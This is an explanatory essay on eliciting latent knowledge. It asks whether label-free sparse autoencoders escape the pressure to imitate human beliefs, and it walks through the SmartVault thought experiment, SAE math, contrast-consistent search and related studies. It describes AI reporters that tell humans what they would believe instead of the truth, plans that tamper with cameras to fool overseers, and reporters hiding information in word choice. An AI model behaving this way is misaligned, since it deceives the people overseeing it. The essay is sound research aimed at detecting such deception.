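# Does training sparse autoencoders without labels avoid the pressure to imitate human beliefs?

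## Reporters, human simulators and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It learns to rebuild that activity from a few active units out of a very large number. When researchers inspect the units, they find that many of them respond to something a person can recognise, such as a famous bridge or a security hole in a program. Because nobody supplies right answers during training, the method also interests people who want to find out what an AI model has learned about the world when nobody can check its answers.

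The obvious approach to that problem is to train the model on questions that people have already answered, but the model can then score well by giving the answer a person would give, whether or not it is true. Some researchers argue that training without human answers removes the incentive to do this. Others reply that language models learn from human writing, so they already contain human beliefs before anyone trains anything on top of them. Judging between these views requires understanding the original problem in some detail, which comes from a thought experiment about a diamond.

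### The diamond vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault. It holds a diamond, a camera, and many sensors and actuators that an AI system operates because people cannot. The system's main component is a predictor, a model that takes the initial camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera would record next. Another model learns how people would rate each predicted video, and a search procedure looks for actions whose video they would rate highly.

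Some actions lead to a bad outcome that looks good on video. A thief might swap the diamond for a fake, or cover the lens with a screen that shows the diamond on its pedestal. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and his co-authors do not want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than a capable system finds plans that defeat them.

The predictor, however, must take the theft into account to predict the footage correctly. If nothing in its computation reflected the screen, it could hardly predict what the camera shows once the screen is up. In this sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering. The report doesn't formally define knowledge, but it lists signs of it. The main sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and the model's predictions are accurate because of this tracking.

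To get at this knowledge, the engineers attach a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's inner computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter needs training examples, but people cannot label scenes they do not understand. So they label easy ones, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The engineers hope that a reporter that answers the easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly.

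### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues show how this hope can fail with a simple model in which the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net, a web of variables linked by probabilities. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net may have no such variable. It might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

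Training could produce a reporter called the direct translator, which finds the diamond among the points and converts its position into the human's categories. It could instead produce the human simulator, which ignores nearly everything the predictor has computed and uses only the footage and the list of actions to infer what a person who saw them would conclude. When the thief puts up a good enough screen, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

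The two reporters give the same answers on the training scenes, because people understand those scenes and correctly conclude what happened. Both reporters therefore get the same loss (the number that training reduces), so training on the labels doesn't favor either one.

That is the favourable case, in which the labellers make no mistakes. Suppose they label 10,000 scenes, and in 20 of them a reflection fools everybody. Training penalises the direct translator for giving the true answer in those 20 scenes, while the human simulator reproduces the mistake and gets a perfect score. One such scene would be enough to put the simulator ahead. The harm comes mainly from systematic errors like these, which a good model of a person would reproduce, because neither reporter can predict random slips.

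Christiano and colleagues thought that label errors could probably be dealt with. One could penalise an answer only if a person is confident that some alternative is better, or train an AI critic to point out possible labelling mistakes. They worried more that a reporter and a human simulator would fit the data equally well even if the labels were perfect. They also considered two kinds of better-informed labeller, the person who planned the trick and people whose AI assistants extend their understanding. In each case, a new simulator that imitates the better-informed person fits the data, and it still fails on anything beyond that person's understanding.

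Something other than the labels must then decide between the simulator and the translator. Simplicity seems a natural candidate, but it favors the translator only while the translation is short. A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, which has a fixed size, whereas a translator needs only a mapping between two sets of concepts, which may grow. The mapping is short if the predictor reasons about solid objects, but if it reasons about molecules, atoms or fields, counting the people in a room takes a longer and longer translation, and at some point imitating a person becomes simpler. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" concedes that the physics example is not realistic, but it considered it plausible in 2021 that translating the inner workings of existing models would already be complex.

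### Activations, features and superposition

Sparse autoencoders learn from a language model's activations instead of from labels. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The individual coordinates of an activation are often hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic studied a small model in which a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

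Researchers have had more luck with directions, which combine many coordinates. According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present:

x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here x is the activation, w₁ might be the direction for "this text is in French", and f₁ is that feature's value on the current token.

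A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly tracks many more properties than it has dimensions. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This works because most features are absent most of the time. For example, a text about Korean cooking is rarely also a web request.

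Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through a small example in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features share a single number h. Each feature is present (1) with probability p, independently of the other, and otherwise absent (0). The network stores h = f₁ − f₂, so a positive h is read as the first feature, a negative h as the second, and zero as neither. This readout fails only when both features are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². If each feature appears on one token in a hundred, both appear together on one in ten thousand, and the readout captures about 99 per cent of the variance of each.

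This readout has to treat positive and negative values differently, so it uses a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A purely linear readout captures no more than half of the variance, however rare the features are. A linear test can therefore show only a weak signal for a feature that is fully present in a network.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

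If activations are sums of a few directions from a large stock, one can try to recover the stock from the activations alone. Statisticians call this dictionary learning, and a sparse autoencoder is a cheap approximation to it that copes with billions of data points. It has two layers. The encoder turns an activation into a list of values, one for each latent. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its value and adds up the results. The baseline version in Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a paper from OpenAI, reads:

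z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The list of latent values is z, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The columns of the matrix W_dec are the latents' directions, and together they make up the dictionary. The two b terms are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt activations at each coordinate. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the latent values times a constant λ that the researchers choose. Gao and colleagues prefer a variant called TopK, whose encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets all others to zero. This fixes the number of active latents in advance, so the loss is just the first term. Neither loss contains a question, an answer or a human rating.

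In a toy example, the activation has two coordinates, and the dictionary has three latents with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120 degrees apart. The encoder uses the same three directions, and the offsets are zero. The input is the activation (2, 0.3).

The encoder measures how far the activation points along each direction and gets 2, −0.74 and −1.26. ReLU sets the negatives to zero, which leaves 2, 0 and 0. The decoder multiplies the first direction by 2 and returns (2, 0). This leaves out the 0.3, so the squared error is 0.09. With λ at 0.1, the penalty adds 0.2, and the loss is 0.29.

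The three directions add up to zero, so the latent values 2, 0 and 0 rebuild exactly the same point, (2, 0), as the values 7, 5 and 5. Reconstruction error is therefore the same for both lists. The penalty is 0.2 for the first list and 1.7 for the second, so training favours the first, which has the smaller values.

Real dictionaries are far larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on the middle layer of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million latents. When the model reads a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge, the encoder computes a value for every latent at each token, and on average fewer than 300 of these values are nonzero. On the tokens that name the bridge, one of the active latents is number 31,164,353, whose strongest activations across the dataset are almost all on references to the bridge. The decoder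 multiplies each active latent's direction by its value and adds the results to approximate the original activation. The researchers labelled the latent "Golden Gate Bridge" after training, when they read the texts on which it was most active, so the label played no part in the training or in these computations.

The approximation is loose, as these dictionaries may leave as much as 35 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained. About 65 per cent of the latents in the largest dictionary were also "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues later reduced the dead share to 7 per cent in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4.

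Templeton and colleagues call the autoencoder's units "features". Shi and colleagues call them "latents" and reserve "features" for what the model itself represents, because the aim is to find out whether the two match. The distinction is useful because a latent that activates on true statements may correspond to the model's own notion of truth or to something else.

The reputation of sparse autoencoders has risen and fallen since 2024. Contributors to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describe them as a valuable tool. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that they may be less effective for acting on concepts researchers already have in mind, but argue that they are especially good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Knowledge that people lack seems to be among the things nobody thought to look for, which is one reason to take the idea seriously.

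### Two ways in for human belief

A sparse autoencoder does not answer questions on its own, so someone has to pick a latent and read its value as "true" or "false". The autoencoder and that reading together form a reporter, which may behave as a direct translator or as a human simulator.

Human beliefs can reach such a reporter through the labels used to train it. In the vault this is the route that matters, because the predictor learns from camera footage and human judgement enters when people label scenes. Without labels, training cannot reward labellers' mistakes. A similar worry led Burns, Ye and colleagues to develop contrast-consistent search, an earlier label-free method that looks for a direction consistent with the logic of true and false. Their paper, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, notes that a model trained to imitate people may reproduce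 their errors, and that a model trained to get high ratings from people may make errors they cannot detect.

The pressure to imitate human beliefs also enters through the text used to pretrain the model. A language model learns by predicting what people wrote, and people write what they believe. Representing what a writer believes, whether or not it is true, helps the model continue a newspaper column or a forum post. A sparse autoencoder is trained only on the model's activations, which contain these representations, so training it without labels does not remove them. Christiano and colleagues touched on this difficulty in 2021, when they wrote that it would become less and less clear whether a language model's words express its own beliefs or a prediction of what a human would say.

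Labels directly reward imitation through the reporter's loss, while pretraining text affects which features the model has in the first place. Training a sparse autoencoder without labels removes the first pressure during training, but not the second. If the model was pretrained on human text, it is still unknown whether the dictionary contains a latent that tracks what the model has computed in cases where people are wrong, or only one that tracks what people think.

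Cases where truth and common belief differ matter most, because the two coincide on ordinary statements, such as that Paris is in France. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that if two features always occur together in the activations, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. A sparse autoencoder trained only on activations from statements that people get right could therefore learn one latent for both truth and common belief, and examining those statements would not show which of the two the latent represents.

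### What there might be to find

The answer depends on what the model contains, and there are three cases to consider. Suppose a language model reads the full log of the SmartVault on the night of the theft. The log has enough detail to infer that the thief put up a screen, but the guard at the monitor doesn't notice the screen. The statement under test is "The diamond is in the vault", which the guard believes even though it is false.

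In the first situation, the model represents truth and human belief separately. One direction in its activations represents whether the diamond is there, and another represents whether the guard thinks it is. A dictionary could include the first direction, which is the one researchers want, but it might not, because it has room for a limited number of features and the training loss determines which ones it learns. Even if the dictionary includes both directions, someone still has to tell them apart, which is hard because they match in almost every case.

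In the second case, the model has a single truth-like feature because it shares human beliefs. It learned from people who trust the monitor, so it trusts the monitor too. A latent for "true" would be active on the statement and would accurately report the model's own view. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer here, because the model's belief is the same mistake that humans make. No training method, with or without labels, could extract a better answer from such a model, so the failure to reveal anything new would not be a fault of sparse autoencoders.

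In the third situation, which is closest to the original report, the model has the information that the diamond is gone but does not encode it in a simple form. Like the predictor with a variable for every point in space, it spreads the information over many activations, and only a complicated function could recover it. A sparse autoencoder learns single directions, each with a single strength, so it cannot express such a function. Milder mismatches may already occur. Shi and colleagues review evidence that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle within a two-dimensional plane. Latents with one direction each can represent such a circle only in pieces, although other researchers have shown that a similar circle can arise from ordinary one-dimensional features squeezed together. If the guard's belief has a simple form and the truth does not, the dictionary will contain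 only the belief.

A model may distinguish truth from popular opinion on some subjects but not others. For example, it might represent the two separately for well-documented misconceptions, but represent only the common view on questions where no text in its training data disputes that view.

The second and third situations are easy to confuse because in both, the only truth-like latent in the dictionary may be one that follows human belief. The model's predictions distinguish them. If the model makes the same mistake as the guard, it will predict that the diamond is still on its pedestal the following week. If it represents the theft in some tangled form, it will predict an insurance claim.

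## The case that training without labels removes the pressure

The optimistic view is that no gradient can reward a sparse autoencoder for copying a human opinion, because the training loss depends only on the language model's activations and the autoencoder's weights. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used such a loss, with the usual reconstruction and sparsity terms, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The activations are fixed data because researchers keep the language model frozen while they train the autoencoder, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes.

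### Thirty wrong labels

Suppose people label 1,000 statements about the SmartVault as true or false, and get 30 wrong because they believe that a green light on the door always means nobody has opened it. A reporter that simulates the labellers matches all 1,000 labels, while a direct translator matches only the 970 correct ones.

The usual loss for such a task is cross-entropy, which for each statement is minus the logarithm of the probability the reporter gave to the label. If both reporters put 99 per cent probability on each of their answers, the average loss is about 0.01 for the simulator and 0.15 for the translator. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the reporter towards the labellers' mistake about the green light.

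Suppose researchers run a language model on the same 1,000 statements and train an autoencoder on the activations. If the labellers correct the 30 wrong labels, the autoencoder's loss and gradients stay the same. They would also stay the same if the labellers reversed all 1,000 labels or had never written any.

Christiano's 2021 essay *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* gives another reason to expect imitation, besides label errors. A model that already predicts people can reuse that machinery to answer questions, whereas honest answers may require new machinery to put the model's knowledge into words. Training without labels eliminates label errors and the reward for reusing the machinery, but the machinery is still in the model. The case for label-free training also doesn't cover anything that happened before the autoencoder's training began. Many chat models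 have already been trained on human ratings, and the effects on their activations are part of the autoencoder's fixed training data.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a real case like the 30 wrong labels while testing whether probes work better on latents than on raw activations, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* One of their 113 datasets, CoLA, labels English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent, from a dictionary of about a million, seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and the sentences where it didn't match the labels often did look ungrammatical. The researchers then had three language models vote on whether 1,000 CoLA sentences were grammatical, and the majority vote differed from the label for 25 per cent of them.

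Next they trained several classifiers on the original labels and tested them on the sentences whose labels the vote had overturned. A classifier that used only the one latent did better than a probe on 128 latents, which did considerably better than logistic regression on the raw activations. The loss argument predicts this order, because logistic regression could adjust its direction to fit the bad labels, whereas the latent's direction was already fixed before the labels were used.

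The result is weaker than it looks, because all the classifiers had about the same accuracy on the full set of corrected labels. The latent must therefore have lost on the correctly labelled sentences roughly what it gained on the mislabelled ones. Logistic regression also flagged many of the mislabelled sentences. When Kantamneni and colleagues flipped labels at random in their other datasets, probes on latents had no advantage on average. Random flips are a poor test of this argument, though, because only systematic errors favour a simulator.

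### What one latent can compute

According to the capacity argument, a sparse autoencoder is far too simple to work out what people would think, as it might need to do to imitate them without being rewarded for it. Each latent's value is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, passed through ReLU or a similarly simple function. The encoder in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still has this form. Larger dictionaries contain more latents, but each one is just as simple.

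A human simulator has to take in the evidence, work out what a person would notice and draw that person's conclusion. One latent can't do even a small part of this. Suppose the vault has two alarms, and the guard thinks a real break-in would set off both, so he dismisses a single alarm as a fault. A latent for "the guard suspects a fault" should be active when exactly one alarm rings. Suppose also that the model represents the alarms along two separate directions and has computed nothing further from them.

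Suppose the two alarms add a and b to the latent's total, and the latent is active when the total exceeds a threshold t. The latent must be inactive when neither alarm rings, so t cannot be negative. For the latent to respond to either alarm alone, a and b must each be greater than t. Then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so for any choice of weights the latent is also active when both alarms ring.

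The language model has many layers and could easily compute the guard's suspicion. If it does and stores the result along a direction, a latent can detect it. The autoencoder cannot simulate a person itself, so a latent that tracks the guard's mistaken beliefs, in cases where no simpler cue would suffice, is evidence that the language model had already computed those beliefs.

Earlier proposals show why the simple encoder matters. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions to the vault problem and received 197 entries. Its *ELK prize results* (2022) sorts them into families (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge). Proposals in one family rewarded the reporter if its answers were useful to a second AI, most often one that tried to guess the predictor's activations from them. The idea was that honest answers would carry useful information about the predictor's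 state in a simple form. Hoagy Cunningham, later the first author of the 2023 autoencoder paper, won a prize for a proposal in this family.

The Center's counterexample was a reporter that hides information in its choice of words, or in made-up answers to questions on which people have no firm view. Other proposals compressed the predictor's state before the reporter read it. Against these, the Center imagined a compressor that runs a human simulator and saves space by keeping only the distinctions a person would make. The Center was unsure whether such a compressor could run in a reasonable time, and it accepted that compression makes a dishonest reporter's job harder. Both counterexamples need a network that can reason about people or about hidden codes. A sparse autoencoder computes only one weighted sum per latent, which is too simple for that reasoning, though its dictionary may have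 other oddities.

A later method, the natural language autoencoder, keeps the reconstruction loss but replaces the simple encoder with a language model that describes an activation in words. A second network then tries to recover the activation from the description. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with more training, the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also included more details that the context did not support. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint misled the model and expose a silent fabrication. Results on every test improved early in training, but long training could make some of them worse.

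*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports a related problem with other methods that use a language model to describe activations. On some tasks, the descriptions seemed to contain only information that the describing model could have got from the original text. A describing model that works this way is close to a human simulator, because it draws its own conclusion from the visible evidence and does not use what the other model computed. So training without labels gives little protection if the network that reads the activations can guess.

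The capacity argument does not depend on labels. A linear probe trained on human answers is about as simple as a latent, so it cannot simulate a person either. But if the model already has a direction for human belief, the 30 wrong labels can push the probe towards it. Training without labels prevents this, and the autoencoder's encoder is too simple to simulate a person itself.

### Questions that nobody can check

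Collin Burns, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, made a broader argument for label-free methods in 2022. He asked how researchers could use experiments on present-day models to learn about future models that know much more than people do. Human feedback works on models at or below human level because people can check their answers. It would stop working on questions nobody can check, so its success today is weak evidence that it will work on later models.

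An unsupervised method does not rely on anyone's ability to check answers. It uses the same kind of data, unlabelled activations, whether a question is easy for people or far beyond them, so the two kinds of question are not basically different for the method. Burns argued that if it recovers correct answers to questions people can check, this may be meaningful evidence that it will also do so on questions they cannot.

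Burns wanted a method that was unsupervised in a strict sense, using neither labels nor the model's outputs. He excluded outputs because, although asking a pretrained model a question requires no collected labels, its reply is essentially a prediction of what a person would write.

He also had reasons to think such a method could work. A text that has been true so far usually stays true, so tracking its accuracy should help a model predict the next sentence. Models often represent useful properties, such as the sentiment of a review, along simple directions. Truth also follows logical rules that few other properties do, so researchers without labeled answers can search for something that follows those rules.

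### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues built contrast-consistent search on these rules. They write out each yes-no question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair, in which exactly one text is true. They run the model on both texts and record the activations at the last token.

The two activations differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". They then fit a probe that turns an activation into a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, the loss for one pair is

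L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by always giving both a probability of 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, is small only when the smaller probability is close to zero. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25. To answer the question, the researchers average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The first probe's average is 0.85, so its answer is "yes".

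This loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true". A probe that gives 1 to every true text and 0 to every false one has zero loss, and so does a probe that does the reverse. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate, which takes one bit of information from the labels. They also describe a way to choose the reading without labels, by using statements joined with "and".

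They tested six models on ten datasets, including ones on sentiment, news topics, reading comprehension and common sense. The averages below leave out one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. "Zero-shot" means asking the model directly, and calibration adjusts for a model's general preference for one answer.

| Method | Uses labels? | Average accuracy | Spread across prompts |
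|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | No | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | No | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| Contrast-consistent search | No | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Logistic regression on activations | Yes | 83.7% | 2.4 |

Contrast-consistent search closed about a quarter of the gap between calibrated zero-shot answers and the probe trained on labels. It also depended less on the wording of the prompt. A probe fitted only to Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 per cent accuracy on other datasets, so it had found something more general than the tone of a review.

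In another test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions before each prompt to try to make the models answer wrongly too. Most models hardly changed, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This is the paper's best evidence that a method can recover something other than a model's output, but it has two weaknesses. When the researchers took activations from the decoder, the part of UnifiedQA that produces the answer, the accuracy of contrast-consistent search fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent. Correctly answered questions also had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have fallen because the format was unfamiliar, not because the model was imitating falsehoods.

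A later method gives Burns's prediction more support. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization, which fine-tunes a pretrained model on labels the model generated itself. On three tasks, this worked as well as training on correct labels and better than training on crowdsourced ones. One of the tasks was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. On tasks where models are far better than people, the method brought out the models' ability significantly better than human labels did. However, it does not meet Burns's strict standard, because the labels come from the model's own outputs.

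Contrast-consistent search starts from a description of how truth behaves and returns one direction that fits it. Sparse autoencoders also train without labels, but they start with no such description and return a long list of directions. In Peng and colleagues' terms, contrast-consistent search takes the concept of truth as an input, while an autoencoder produces concepts as outputs.

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can contain one latent for truth and another for common belief, which is a clear advantage for finding out what a model knows. A single run of contrast-consistent search returns only one direction, which may be either of them or a mixture. But the autoencoder's loss does not favor directions that behave like truth. Burns's argument about questions beyond human level is also harder to apply to a dictionary. Researchers can score the answers from contrast-consistent search on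 ordinary questions and then trust the same procedure on harder ones. A dictionary gives no answers to score until someone has chosen a latent, and the argument does not cover that choice.

### Judging models by how they reach their answers

In 2024 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks proposed a use for dictionaries that does not depend on using them to answer questions. Developers generally prefer models whose outputs people approve of, but a model can win approval either by being honest or by being good at appearing honest. Most proposals for supervising very capable models try to make this difference visible in the outputs, for example by having two models debate each other or by breaking a task into steps that a person can check. Marks assumed that these methods had failed and that nobody could tell the two kinds of model apart by their outputs. He proposed examining the processing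 that produces the outputs instead, an approach he called cognition-based oversight.

He stated the problem precisely for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Two classifiers, C₁ and C₂, give the same output for every input in some set, but they differ on a wider range of inputs, where one is more accurate. The task is to identify the more accurate one using the classifiers' internal activations, without labelled examples on which they disagree. In the hard version, researchers also cannot see unlabelled inputs from outside the first set.

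The direct translator and the human simulator are an example of this problem because they give the same answer for every statement simple enough for people to judge.

Researchers can also compare them by using a dictionary. They find the latents that contribute most to a classifier's output, work out what each one responds to, and ask whether the classifier should be using that information. In the SHIFT experiment, Marks and his colleagues did this with a small language model and found that a classifier for people's professions relied mostly on gender.

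Marks thought the method was most likely to work against measurement tampering. Suppose one classifier predicts whether the diamond is in the vault, and another predicts whether the cameras will show it there. The second classifier's output must depend on information about the cameras, even when nobody has tampered with them. If the dictionary contains latents for cameras, a researcher could notice this dependence without knowing where the diamond is. This is perhaps the most promising part of the optimistic case, because people only need to recognise what a latent is about, which is much easier than judging whether a statement is true.

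### What the proponents concede

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if some direction in the activations separates true statements from false ones. This requires the model to be able to judge whether a statement is true, and to do so while reading it. They did not test models that were actively lying, because they knew of no suitable way to do so.

Burns himself also cautioned that the results did not show that future models will represent truth in a simple way on questions people cannot answer, or that the method could recover knowledge beyond the human level. A very capable model might contain a great deal of knowledge that is not connected to sentences, much as a game-playing program can have excellent concepts for chess and none for English. Burns added that the results did not show the method could tell a model's own belief from what a person would say, although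 he expected that additional label-free tests could separate them. All ten datasets came with answers that people accept, so a probe for common belief could have scored the same.

Marks expected his procedure to fail on the general version of the vault problem. The dictionary might contain one latent for "true" and another for "true according to smart humans", and he saw no way for researchers to tell them apart with the available tools. Researchers interpret a latent by looking at the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely, so they are still studying inputs and outputs, which cognition-based oversight was supposed to replace. Marks hoped researchers could learn more by tracing how latents affect one another inside the model, but in 2024 this was still a direction for research.

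## The case that pretraining has already put human beliefs there

Marks worries that a dictionary might contain a latent for "true according to smart humans", which could happen even without labels. On the sceptical view, pretraining has already rewarded the language model for developing such a feature, and the autoencoder learns it along with the model's other features.

### The writer's next word as a label

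Pretraining has the same mathematical form as training on labels. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the cross-entropy loss depends on the probability it assigned to the token the writer used, which serves as the label.

Pretraining text can contain the same 30 errors as the labels. Suppose it includes 1,000 reports in which guards write that the vault door was "opened" or "untouched" overnight, and in 30 of them the guard is mistaken because the light was green. A model that predicts the true word then scores worse than one that predicts the word the guard believes, by the same margin that separated the direct translator from the human simulator. During pretraining, however, the gradient changes the language model itself, including the activations that the autoencoder will learn to rebuild.

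Knowing who is writing lowers the loss further. Suppose 60 per cent of the people on a forum believe that goldfish forget everything within seconds, and 40 per cent do not. If the model cannot tell the two groups apart, its average loss on a word that reveals the writer's view is at best 0.67. If earlier sentences give the writer away and the model puts 99 per cent on the right word, the loss is 0.01. In general,

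P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | kind of writer, text) × P(kind of writer | text)

where the sum runs over the kinds of people who might have written the text. A model need not carry out this sum explicitly. But its predictions must come close to the result, and for that it needs some estimate of who is writing and what such people believe.

Representing the truth also helps a model predict text, because people are right about most ordinary things. The argument that pretraining instills human beliefs is strongest for questions that everybody gets wrong. If the truth has left no trace in the text, predicting it instead of what people believe raises the model's loss every time. Often there is some trace, such as an insurance claim after a theft, and then representing what happened helps with prediction. So pretraining always rewards tracking what writers believe, but it rewards tracking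 the truth only where the truth affects what someone writes.

### What models infer about writers

If this argument is right, models should be good at inferring facts about a writer that the text does not state. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) tested this on real Reddit profiles. Language models inferred attributes such as location, income and sex with up to 85 per cent accuracy on their first guess and up to 95 per cent within three guesses, at about a hundredth of the cost and in a 240th of the time that people needed. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) called the ability well established, although it studies how six leading models misjudge a writer's age.

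Some of this information is easy to extract. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) converted Reddit comments into vectors with embedding models, networks that summarise a text as a list of numbers. Simple classifiers on these vectors, such as logistic regression, could often identify a writer's personality type, country or gender better than a naive guess, though results varied by forum and attribute.

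Models do much worse at naming individuals. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet correctly named the author of a quotation only about 21 to 27 per cent of the time, and several other models were below 10 per cent. But a rough idea of the writer may be enough to predict their opinions. In an interview with Filan (2024), Vikrant Varma, who then led Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders, described a text that contains a false statement Republicans would endorse, in a context that suggests a Republican writer. Both the statement's truth value and the Republican's belief are useful to the model, and Varma thought it unclear which would be more prominent.

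These studies measured personal attributes, not beliefs, and did not look for separate features inside a language model. *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* proposes looking for them by running many texts by one author through a model and an autoencoder, then keeping the latents that stay active whatever the topic. "Truesight" is its name for a model's ability to infer hidden facts about an author, and the latents might include ones for "from San Diego" or "25 years old". The paper reports no results, so more direct evidence about beliefs has to come from experiments in which researchers put someone's opinion into the prompt.

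### Two theorems about consistency

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) ran such experiments at Google DeepMind in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They mainly tested contrast-consistent search, Burns and colleagues' method of looking for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite answers. Before the experiments, they proved that the method's loss does not single out truth.

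Their first theorem says that any yes-no property of questions gives a probe with the lowest possible loss. Let h be the property, with h = 1 if a question has it and h = 0 otherwise. Define a probe that gives the "Yes" text the probability p⁺ = h and the "No" text the probability p⁻ = 1 − h. Then:

Consistency loss: [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

Confidence loss: [min(p⁺, p⁻)]² = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is zero

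Answer: ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)] = ½[h + h] = h

For example, let h be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so the probe outputs "yes". "Is Paris in France?" has 15, so it outputs "no". The loss is zero in both cases.

The other theorem covers probes that give intermediate probabilities. Given any probe and any list of desired answers, we can replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the probe's answer differs from the list. The new probe gives exactly the answers on the list and has the same loss as the old one. The earlier probe, which gave 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", would switch to 0.1 and 0.8, and its averaged answer would fall from 0.85 to 0.15.

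This proof needs a small correction to the loss. The original confidence term rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1, so Farquhar and colleagues use the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ instead. In the example, this minimum is 0.1 both before and after the change. The consistency loss also stays the same, at 0.01, so the total loss remains 0.02.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A linear probe can answer by counting letters only if the activations contain the information it needs. Varma told Filan that "all of the burden then falls on what is simple to extract". What is simple to extract depends on the model and the prompt, so the team ran experiments.

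### Banana, shed and Alice

They used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, as well as T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions. Besides contrast-consistent search, they tested two standard label-free methods on the difference between the two activations in each pair. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and k-means sorts them into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds. With ordinary prompts, all the label-free methods classified film reviews well.

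In the first experiment, the researchers added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. With Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, no better than chance. Principal component analysis and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead. The probes from contrast-consistent search split into groups, and a substantial number identified the word with 100 per cent accuracy.

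It is odd that contrast-consistent search could do this, because both texts in a pair end in the same word. A direction for "Banana" alone would give both texts the same probability, which the consistency loss penalises. The probe must have found a combination, such as "Banana with positive, or Shed with negative". As with the guard's two alarms, a weighted sum of the parts cannot compute this combination, so the model must already have computed something like it. Varma told Filan he was not sure what the model was computing.

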